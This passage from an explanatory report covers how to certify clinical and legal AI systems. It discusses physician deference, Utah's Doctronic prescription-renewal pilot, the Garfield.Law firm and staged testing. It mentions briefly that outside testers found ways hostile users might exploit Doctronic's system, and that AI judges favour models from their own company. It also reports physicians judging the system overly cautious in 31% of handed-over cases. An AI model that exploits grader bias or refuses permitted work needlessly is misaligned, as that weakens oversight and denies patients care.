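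A certifier can measure how much physicians defer to the system by planting errors, as in the work sample, if it stops those errors from reaching the pharmacy. It can also have physicians decide a random tenth of requests before they see the system's answer. If they agree with the system 94% of the time in those cases and 99% of the time in the others, the difference is a rough measure of deference, although some of it will come from cases where the system's answer included something the physician had missed.

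Partial checking also misses errors. If physicians review only the cases that the system flags as difficult, they will never see the mistakes it makes confidently. A random sample avoids this bias but finds few errors. Suppose a system handles 20,000 requests a month and makes 20 serious errors. An audit of 5% of requests will catch one of them on average, and about 36% of the time it will catch none. Audits can estimate the error rate over many months, but they protect very few patients. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares monitoring from a distance to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office.

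Harm can also take weeks to appear, and until then a harmful case looks the same as a harmless one. If a clinic renews 100 prescriptions a week and follows each patient for eight weeks, by the end of week ten it has issued 1,000 renewals but completed follow-up for only 200. If no harm has appeared, the upper bound on the rate of harm is then 1.5%, five times the 0.3% that 1,000 completed cases would give. Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks before they looked up each patient's final diagnosis, and a probation needs a similar delay before supervisors count a case as free of harm.

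The reviewer may also have worse judgment than the AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor, treated 9,691 patients with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. An expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. The panel judged about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of the cases.

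A certifier that counted every ignored alert as an AI error would have recorded an error rate of 23% instead of about 4%. Disagreements therefore need a second judge. The results apply less to physicians, who have much longer training, and they cover only cases where the AI had already found fault with the notes.

### Whether a physician must approve every decision

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that this oversight may soon make care worse.

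Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made its results worse. They give two reasons for this. People, especially experts, tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to correct it. Emanuel and colleagues predict that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some medical tasks, perhaps many, autonomously.

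They also acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of the four have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop", as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports, but this doesn't address the evidence. Ranji makes a more specific criticism in a post about the article in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, pointing out that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, does not always help patients. In the Kenyan trial, the AI improved the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in the notes, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. The adjusted estimate favoured the AI, but the difference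 could have been due to chance. Ranji's point is still valid, but the trial can't settle the dispute, because the clinical officers were free to ignore good advice and often did.

Vinay Prasad, another critic, objects that in studies where AI beats physicians, a human expert has usually assembled and checked the case first, and that AMIE's score fell to 56% with real patients. The first objection is strong, but the second is misleading because 56% is the share of cases in which AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first. Physicians also rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses, cut to the same length, without knowing the source of each, and found no clear difference in quality.

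Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler answered such criticism in a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published on his blog. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees with them that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks they undervalue what physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments. The title refers to the idea that a hotel may not realize what else its doorman did until it has replaced him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians' mistakes cause deaths, unlike keeping a doorman.

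They also cite a study of 461 real online visits, in which an AI system's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to them. But the physicians may not have read them, and Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients' complaints were simple, the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, and in 21% of cases the system was not confident enough to make one, so someone else still has to treat those patients.

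Another objection would apply even if the AI were more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an argument by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, one of the leaders of the Boston study, that AI cannot take on the responsibilities of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome. This is a good argument for having a named physician answer for the service, but a weaker one for having a physician approve every renewal, because a hurried click adds little responsibility.

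The result of the meta-analysis depends on whether the human or the system is better, and nobody knows that about a new system in a particular clinic. A certifier therefore has a reason to begin with human approval, because the clinic can find out during that stage if it keeps both the system's original decision and the final one, and independent experts grade a sample of each. Here are invented results for two versions of a system, per 1,000 requests.

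| | Serious errors by the system | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 20 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Later version | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Review prevents seven serious errors with the early version and causes three with the later one. The physician should therefore keep approving every request with the early version. Compulsory approval makes patients less safe with the later one, and the physician's time would be better spent on the requests that the system hands over.

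## Probations under way: prescriptions in Utah and a law firm in England

Doctronic's prescription renewal service in Utah is probably the closest any AI system has come to a supervised probation in public. Physicians review its decisions, the state publishes some of the results, and the company expects the amount of review to decrease as evidence accumulates.

### The agreement

The state and the company announced the service on 6 January 2026, but the agreement's 12-month term had begun when they signed it in October. That left only about nine months of the term for the service to operate.

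The waiver covers physicians as well as software. The licensing division agreed not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice and relaxed some telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures the public in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is not quite right, because the terms the state signed largely protect the named physician from discipline in this one role, although patients can still sue.

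Doctronic's terms of service also made it harder for an injured patient to get compensation. The terms included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance for AI-related claims or self-insure.

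The drug list in the agreement has 192 entries. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short-course antibiotics. Utah clinicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and Doctronic dropped several more drugs on their advice. Flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, have since come off the list. In May, the office also proposed that the system never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and that patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

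Patients pay $4 per renewal. Medical Economics reported that this covers identity verification, which seems to conflict with the agreement, under which Doctronic pays for verification. An ordinary video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians costs $39. If patients pay that price when the system hands them over to a physician, the company earns more from a handover than from a renewal. The office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases, but a certifier should also check whether it gains by handing over more.

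### How much the physicians review

The agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the signed agreement in two ways. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics both reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello, gives the same figure. But the state later changed the rule, and each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that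 group and only with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two, but under the agreement, sampling starts in phase three.

The change to the first rule makes the probation much stricter. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians will have to approve 2,250 renewals in advance, 250 for each group, before all the drugs reach phase two. By Nonalgorithmic's count, the system had completed fewer than 600 requests by September, so at most two groups could have reached 250.

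However, the classes mix drugs with very different risks. The class for preventing blood clots contains aspirin as well as apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and ticagrelor. The class could qualify with 200 renewals of aspirin and only 50 of the other four drugs combined. By the 3/n rule, 50 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of 6%. A certifier should count the riskiest drugs separately.

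The agreement also lacks pass marks. Its measures for phase one include the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but it sets no required level for either. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, since a system that approved everything would get the highest score.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians agreed with the system on 97% of all recommendations. Physicians judged the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it handed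 over.

For every 1,000 decisions, the percentages work out as follows.

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| **System handed the case over** | **280** |
| Physician agreed | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

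Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, called the review "very reasonable". The direction of the errors is reassuring, because it is better for a new system to waste some time by handing over too many cases than to renew too many prescriptions. The state said it welcomed the caution.

It is harder to say how much the figures prove, because neither the state nor the company seems to have published the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the system made 100 recommendations, an observed agreement of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from 84% to 95%. With 500 recommendations, the range would be 88% to 93%.

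The percentages may also leave out many patients. The system recommended renewal in 72% of the cases in the May results, but by September it had completed only about a quarter of the requests it had received, so the May results probably cover only requests that reached a decision. Some of the other patients may have given up or failed the identity check, and a certifier would want to know how many of them went without their drugs.

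### Why 97% is generous

The second physician agreed with the system in about two thirds of the cases where the first had objected. Those judgments may well be right, since physicians differ in how much information they want. But nobody seems to have rechecked the cases the first physician approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

Suppose the two physicians are interchangeable. Out of 100 recommendations, the first objects to 9, and the second reviews only those 9 and disagrees with 6 of the objections. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91, we would expect about 6 new objections. Both physicians would then approve 85 recommendations, they would split on 12, and both would object to 3. The system would score 97% if one physician's approval is enough and 85% if both must approve.

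In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the two interchangeable physicians would agree with each other on 88 recommendations in 100. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the system is as good as a physician, because the reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about bleeding, a reviewer could notice the omission but could not know the answer. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and may have deferred to a recommendation already on the screen.

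The results do make it possible to estimate Cohen's kappa. The physicians would apparently have renewed about 742 requests in 1,000 (the 655 they approved and the 87 they thought the system should have). They agreed with the system's choice in 848 of the 1,000. Chance alone would produce about 606 agreements, so kappa is

(.848 − .606) / (1 − .606) ≈ .61

This is well above chance, though much less impressive than 97%. Deference by the reviewers would make even .61 too high.

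Agreement also doesn't show what happened to patients. The Utah Department of Commerce said at launch, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), that the state was tracking whether people got their refills on time and kept taking their drugs, along with safety and cost. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. Outside testers had also found ways that a hostile user might exploit the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

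Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the May results will apply to an earlier version. The tuned system would be less cautious, so the additional renewals it approved would most need checking.

### The board, the college and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

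The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because physicians reviewed every refill. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the plan included many of their suggestions. In a footnote, it said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

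The state had a good case for continuing phase one if the reviewers were paying attention. It had a weaker answer to the complaint that it had left out the board that advises it on licensing doctors. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor. They consult doctors, but those doctors can't stop the pilot. The board did gain some influence through a working group of its members, which now meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals before they are approved.

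The American College of Physicians wrote to the board in June with a more precise objection. It accepted that physicians were reviewing every decision, and focused on the plan to end those reviews. The college argued that high agreement between physicians and the tool does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently, and that reviewers may trust an algorithm's recommendation too much. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any move to autonomous renewals.

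The state has since started an independent evaluation, but no results seem to be public yet. Those results matter more than another few months of the company's own figures. The evaluators should have outside physicians recheck some of the renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved on first review.

In July, physicians were still checking every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's original term ended in October. In its published answers, the office still describes the pilot as current but says that any continuation requires a decision, which it does not seem to have announced. The service may also need federal permission. Some experts think Doctronic's system falls under the FDA's authority over medical AI, while the company considers it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press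 whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### Utah's later pilots

Utah has approved several more pilots without waiting for the first to finish. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four companies: Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI and Nolla. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined.

Legion renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Its system must hand over a patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania, is pregnant, or asks for a person. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's original agreement did not. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first phase and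 9 in the second.

Setting the thresholds in advance was an improvement, but they may be the wrong thresholds. Doctronic's system would have failed with 91% agreement, or even 97%. A competent physician might fail too, if Doctronic's reviewers agree with one another only about nine times in ten. Legion's cases may be more clear-cut, since its drug list is narrower. If they aren't, its system is very unlikely to pass unless the reviewers defer to it, and the more they defer, the higher its score. A limit on serious errors, as judged by experts who don't work for the company, would avoid this problem.

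The pilot with Nolla goes beyond renewals. Its system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and other topical drugs from an approved list, so patients can receive a drug that no clinician has prescribed to them before. Another company, Expect Fitness, may assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises.

Mello had warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one AI system quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first envisioned. Utah went from renewals to diagnosis in about nine months, with only one set of early results from the first pilot. But a mistake with an acne cream usually does less harm than a mistake with apixaban. Utah requires more evidence as the possible harm grows, so Nolla's new prescriptions may need less evidence than some of Doctronic's renewals.

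The office has asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals. It is also considering several permanent systems of regulation. One resembles a doctor's path to a licence, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

### Garfield in England

The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law in 2025 under its ordinary rules for law firms, with no waiver. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. It charges £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 to file a claim, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm*. Other law firms can offer the service under their own names. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that Garfield was considering expanding next into small housing disrepair claims.

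The system does not do two of the hardest parts of a lawyer's job. It is not allowed to propose case law, and Legal Era reports that the firm also gives no advice on the merits of a case, so clients have to judge for themselves whether a claim is worth bringing.

The system takes no step without the client's approval. A client is well placed to spot that an invoice has the wrong amount or that the customer has already paid. But someone who could not afford a solicitor is unlikely to spot a legal mistake, so client approval mainly catches factual errors. The firm relies on its own supervision and monitoring to catch other errors, and oversees claims more closely during the launch period. The Solicitors Regulation Authority did not announce how many outputs a solicitor must read, or what would justify reading fewer.

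Its main safeguard is that the named solicitors responsible for the system could lose their careers over a serious failure, so they have a strong reason to check its work. The Law Society of Ireland reported in *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) that Ian Jeffery, the chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, called the authorisation a significant milestone and said that safeguards were essential.

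Since then, the public evidence has been mostly the firm's total of about 600 claims and the freelancer's £7,000 award. These show that people use the service and that it can prepare a successful claim, but not how many claims had errors or failed, or how many people received demands for money they didn't owe. The regulator promised to monitor the firm closely but does not seem to have published any findings.

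### What each regulator checked

| | Doctronic in Utah | Garfield in England |
|---|---|---|
| Before permission | Safety plan and drug list, reviewed by clinicians | The firm's processes for quality, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and invented case law |
| At the start | A physician approves every renewal | The client approves every step, and the firm supervises more closely |
| Reports to the regulator | Monthly figures, complaints and known harms | None announced |
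| Condition for less review | 250 renewals per drug group and the state's approval | None announced |
| Who answers for mistakes | The company and a named physician, with some protection from discipline | Named solicitors, with no special protection |
| Published results | Agreement rates for five months | None from the regulator |

The English regulator puts more pressure than Utah does on the people behind the system, but learns much less about the system itself. This approach is easier to defend for small debts, where money can correct most mistakes, than it would be for blood thinners. It still does little for the person facing a claim, who has no say in approving it and may have to hire a solicitor to respond if it is mistaken.

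Neither regulator seems to have tested the system itself on realistic cases before letting it serve the public. Utah had only the company's urgent-care study, although a physician could have graded a work sample based on past renewal requests in less than a week. The office now plans to have outside evaluators review the clinical and technical aspects of new proposals, and they could start with such a test.

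## Combining the stages into a decision

Whether Utah should have required an exam and a work sample before Doctronic's system served patients depends on how much each would have added to the physicians' checks. A certifier that uses all three stages also needs a way to combine their results into one decision.

### Hurdles and weighted totals

With *successive hurdles*, a candidate must pass each stage before taking the next. With a *weighted total*, the certifier multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and sets one pass mark for the sum. A high score on one test can then make up for a low score on another.

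Employers have good reasons to use totals. A hurdle records only whether a candidate passed, not by how much. Ock and Oswald (2018) simulated both methods in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* and found that totals selected people who performed better on average. Totals were also worth more to the employer in most conditions, even though hurdles reduce the cost of testing.

*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, part of the manual for the personnelSelectionUtility software package, gives an example in which hurdles are better than giving every applicant every test. An employer has 500 applicants for 100 jobs, and giving them all four tests costs $500,000. Limiting the most expensive test, an interview, to the quarter who did best on the other three reduces the total to $162,500. The average hire then performs 0.57 standard deviations above the average applicant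 instead of 0.59, but the money saved is worth more than the lost performance.

Relying on a total score across the stages is dangerous when one kind of error can be fatal. Spector points out in *Equations or Hurdles in Selection* that a very high score on one skill can hide a serious deficiency in another. The pass mark in this invented example is 85.

| | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
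| Exam | 30% | 98 | 80 |
| Routine renewals | 50% | 96 | 82 |
| Noticing warning signs | 20% | 50 | 96 |
| **Total** | | **87.4** | **84.2** |

System A passes even though it misses half the warning signs, and System B fails. Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because even if warning signs counted for half the total, a system could miss 30% of them and still reach 85 by being perfect at everything else.

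The certifier should therefore set a separate hurdle for each error that could cause serious harm, and use a total score for skills that can make up for one another. It should also keep the hurdles few, because even a system that is fit for the role can fail one by chance. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten hurdles, and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

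### What a second test adds

*Incremental validity* is the improvement in prediction that a test brings when the certifier already has the results of another. If r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the validities of two tests and r<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between their scores, the best weighted total has a validity of

R = √[(r<sub>1</sub>² + r<sub>2</sub>² − 2r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>r<sub>12</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>12</sub>²)]

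Among human workers, validity averages .40 for job knowledge tests and .33 for work samples. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, adding the work sample to the test raises validity from .40 to .52. If they correlate at .5, validity rises only to .43, and at .8 the work sample adds nothing.

A test that predicts performance less well on its own can therefore add more to a combination. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports a correlation with job performance of .54 for work samples and .41 for integrity tests. But adding an integrity test to a mental ability test raised the combined correlation to .65, while adding a work sample raised it to .63, because work sample scores were correlated with mental ability and integrity scores were not. Later research lowered several of these figures, but the principle still holds. When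 Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors using the newer estimates, conscientiousness got a weight of about zero (−.04), although it predicts performance when used alone.

The way the certifier combines the scores also affects how well they predict performance. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that a second test can add nothing, or even make prediction worse, when employers weight tests equally or use them as hurdles. For example, an equally weighted total of two uncorrelated tests with validities of .40 and .10 has a validity of .35, which is lower than that of the first test alone.

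### Three stages, one example

Suppose 1,000 systems are tested for the job of renewing prescriptions, and 300 are fit for it. The exam passes 95% of fit systems and 60% of unfit ones. The work sample passes 90% of fit systems and 20% of unfit ones, and probation passes 95% of fit systems and 5% of unfit ones. These rates are invented, and we assume for now that each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'.

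| | Fit systems left | Unfit systems left | Share that are fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After the exam | 285 | 420 | 40% |
| After the work sample | 257 | 84 | 75% |
| After the probation | 244 | 4 | 98% |

The same result follows from the odds. There are 300 fit systems for every 700 unfit ones at the start, and each pass multiplies these odds by the pass rate of fit systems divided by that of unfit ones:

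(300/700) × (.95/.60) × (.90/.20) × (.95/.05) ≈ 58

For each unfit system that passes all three stages, 58 fit ones pass, so 98% of the systems that pass are fit. But 56 of the 300 fit systems (19%) fail: 15 in the exam, 28 in the work sample and 13 in the probation.

Leaving out each stage in turn shows what it adds. Without the probation, 75% of the systems that pass are fit. Without the work sample the figure is 93%, and without the exam it is 97%. The exam therefore raises the final share by only about one percentage point, and it rejects 13 fit systems that would otherwise have passed.

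The 98% figure depends largely on the assumption that probation passes only 5% of unfit systems, and nobody seems to have measured this rate for AI. If reviewers became less careful and probation passed 20% of unfit systems, the final share would fall to 94%.

### A weakness that every stage misses

A system could pass all three stages even if it never asks patients about painkillers they buy without a prescription, some of which are dangerous to take with apixaban. The exam questions list every medicine the patient takes, so the system answers them correctly. The old files in the work sample contain only what the original clinician recorded. During probation, the reviewing physician sees only the answers to questions the system asked.

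Suppose that 28 of the 700 unfit systems have a weakness like this and pass each stage as often as fit systems do, while the other 672 do slightly worse than before. The three stages would still pass 60%, 20% and 5% of the unfit systems if each were given to all the applicants, so measuring the stages separately would show no change. But about 24 unfit systems would now pass all three stages instead of 4, and the share of systems passing all three that are fit would fall from 98% to 91%.

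Adding more stages that miss this weakness cannot raise the share of passing systems that are fit above 300/328, or about 91%, because the 28 systems with the weakness pass as often as the 300 fit ones. The certifier needs a check that uses different information. For example, it could telephone a sample of patients and ask what medicines they take, or hire actors to play patients who mention ibuprofen only if the system asks.

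Using an AI model to grade all three stages could create such a weakness. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges were especially likely to overrate models from their own company. A judge from another company isn't always independent. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two companies' models. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of judge and candidate against known answers.

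There is some evidence that combining models from different companies helps. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review medical advice, mixed teams did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. The gains also depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

### Why cheap tests come first

The table below compares the stages. The figures for physician time assume 320 work-sample cases and 1,000 probation cases, at five minutes per case, and an exam graded mostly by software.

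| | Exam | Work sample | Probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician time per system | 4 hours | 27 hours | 83 hours |
| Time to a result | Days | Weeks | Months |
| Patients at risk during the test | None | None | Those whose errors reviewers miss |
| A pass multiplies the odds of fitness by | 1.6 | 4.5 | 19 |
| A fail divides them by | 8 | 8 | 19 |

Failing the exam is as informative as failing the work sample, which takes nearly seven times as much physician time.

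If the stages' mistakes are independent, the order of the stages does not change which systems pass all three, but it greatly changes how much physician time the testing takes. Testing 1,000 systems takes about 51,000 hours with the exam first and the probation last, and about 93,000 hours in the reverse order. The risk to patients changes even more, because 84 unfit systems reach real patients when the exam comes first and all 700 do when the probation comes first.

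A simple way to order the stages is to divide the hours each one takes per applicant by the share of applicants it would reject if it came first. This gives 14 hours per rejection for the exam, 46 for the work sample and 122 for the probation. Because the exam takes so few hours per rejection, it saves nearly 10,000 hours overall, which makes it worth having even though it adds only a percentage point to the final share. The saving will shrink if almost every applicant learns to pass.

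### What hiring tests would achieve

In 1939, Taylor and Russell published tables for estimating what share of an employer's hires will succeed, given the share of all applicants who would succeed, the share the employer hires, and the validity of its test. In an example from personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, half the applicants would succeed, the employer hires a fifth of all applicants, and the validity is .35. About 70% of the people it hires succeed, but it also turns away 72% of the applicants who would have succeeded.

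The same method provides a check on the three-stage example, where about a quarter of the applicants pass. Suppose a certifier used only one work sample, with a validity of .33, and passed the top quarter. If 30% of the applicants were fit, only about 46% of those who passed would be fit. A single test would need a validity above .95 to reach 98%, far higher than any hiring test has.

The tables are based on a bell curve of ability, so many candidates are only just fit or only just unfit, and any test will have trouble telling them apart. The three-stage example is easier because it gives every unfit system the same chance of passing. A probation also measures the system's actual work, so it could be much more accurate than a hiring test. Still, a certifier that claims 98% should have to show that its stages are strong enough to support that figure.

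### One system, millions of decisions

Employers also estimate what a test is worth in money. The usual formula, which Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, trace to work by Brogden in 1949, has this form when the benefit lasts several years:

gain = N × T × r × SD × z − C

Here N is the number of people hired, T is how many years they stay, r is the test's validity, and SD is the standard deviation of the yearly value of their work. The average test score of those hired is z, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and C is the cost of testing.

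personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility* gives the example of 100 people who stay for three years, chosen from the top fifth of applicants by a test with a validity of .35. If SD is $50,000 and the testing costs $75,000, the gain over hiring at random is about $7.3 million. But few employers hire at random. If the existing method has a validity of .20, the gain from replacing it is only $3.1 million.

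The value of a better test can depend more on the importance of the job than on the size of the improvement. Cabrera and Raju calculate that raising validity by .25 is worth $7,243 per hire when the standard deviation of job performance in dollars (SD) is $30,000, while raising it by .65 is worth $3,139 when SD is $5,000. They also report that managers often reject such estimates, partly because supervisors disagree widely about SD.

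The formula adds up the value of many separate hires, so the good ones make up for the bad. A certifier that approves one system for 2 million requests a year is making a single choice. The expected benefit is then

V × [qB − (1 − q)H] − C

where V is the number of requests and q is the probability that the system is fit. B is the benefit per request if it is fit, and H is the harm per request if it is not. Apart from the cost of testing, approval is worthwhile when q is greater than H/(B + H).

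The earlier harm scores, which count an unsafe renewal as ten needless delays, can be used to calculate B and H. Per 1,000 requests, the scores were 140 for the AI system, 180 for the median practitioner and 300 for a three-week wait. An unfit system that approved every request would make all 50 unsafe renewals and score 500.

| Patients' alternative | Benefit if the system is fit | Harm if it is unfit | Probability of fitness needed |
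|---|---|---|---|
| Median practitioner | 40 | 320 | 89% |
| Three-week wait | 160 | 200 | 56% |

If patients could otherwise see a practitioner, the certifier needs all three stages. The exam and work sample provide only 75%, which is not enough. All three stages provide 91% after allowing for a shared weakness, which is barely enough. At 2 million requests a year, a false pass would do as much harm as 64,000 extra unsafe renewals.

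The cost of testing hardly matters at this scale. All three stages take 114 hours of physician time for one system, or about 0.2 seconds per request. A certifier could make the work sample ten times as large and still spend less than a second per request. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to skip a later stage for a system that millions of people will use, though it is a good reason to screen many applicants with an exam.

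### The cost of refusing a good system

For patients who face a three-week wait, a 75% chance that the system is fit exceeds the 56% needed to approve it. Refusing it at that point would make them worse off on average, and refusing a fit system would harm them four times as much as it would harm patients who have a practitioner.

In their study of medical advice, Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any AI system in the main analysis. This is a strong argument against treating refusal as the safe choice. But in these cases a doctor had already asked a specialist for help, and most of the patients would have received some care even without an answer. The 37% figure therefore overstates the risk of doing nothing about an ordinary prescription renewal.

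A certifier can put a system on probation instead of refusing it or granting it full independence, so patients get care while the certifier collects evidence. A system that has passed the exam and work sample could start renewing prescriptions for people who don't have a doctor, with a physician approving each renewal. This only works if enough physicians are available, and a shortage of them may be why those patients had to wait for care.

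Letting systems try again also reduces wrongful refusals. Suppose each system that fails the work sample may take a new version of it once, with the same chance of passing. The number of fit systems lost over all three stages falls from 56 to 32, while the number of unfit systems that pass rises from 4 to about 8. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what other systems are available. Refusing a system does patients little harm if ten certified ones already serve them, but may leave them with nothing if it would have been the first.

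### Rules for low-risk and high-risk roles

For a low-risk task, such as renewing vitamin D prescriptions or sending payment reminders, an unfit system might do about as much harm as a fit one does good. Approval is then worthwhile if the system is more than 50% likely to be fit. If an exam and a work sample bring that probability to 75%, the margin is reasonable and the system could start work with random audits. A weighted total of the scores is acceptable for these tasks because a person can correct most of the mistakes.

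For a high-risk task, such as renewing apixaban or answering a counterclaim, the certifier should use all three stages, with a separate hurdle for each error that could cause serious harm, and add at least one check that uses information the other stages don't have. If an unfit system would do 20 times as much harm as a fit one does good, the probability that the system is fit has to be above 95%. If it would do 100 times as much, the probability has to be above 99%, which is higher than in the example even after all three stages. A professional should then keep approving each decision, as long as their review still prevents more errors than it adds.

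## Credential inflation: how a pass loses its meaning

An exam that 60% of unfit AI systems pass this year may let through 90% of them next year, even if the questions get no easier. Among people, *credential inflation* happens when a qualification becomes so common that it distinguishes less between candidates, and employers demand more qualifications. Social scientists have argued about its causes since the 1970s. Their disagreement matters for AI too, because a rise in passes can come from better candidates or a weaker test.

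### What makes a credential informative

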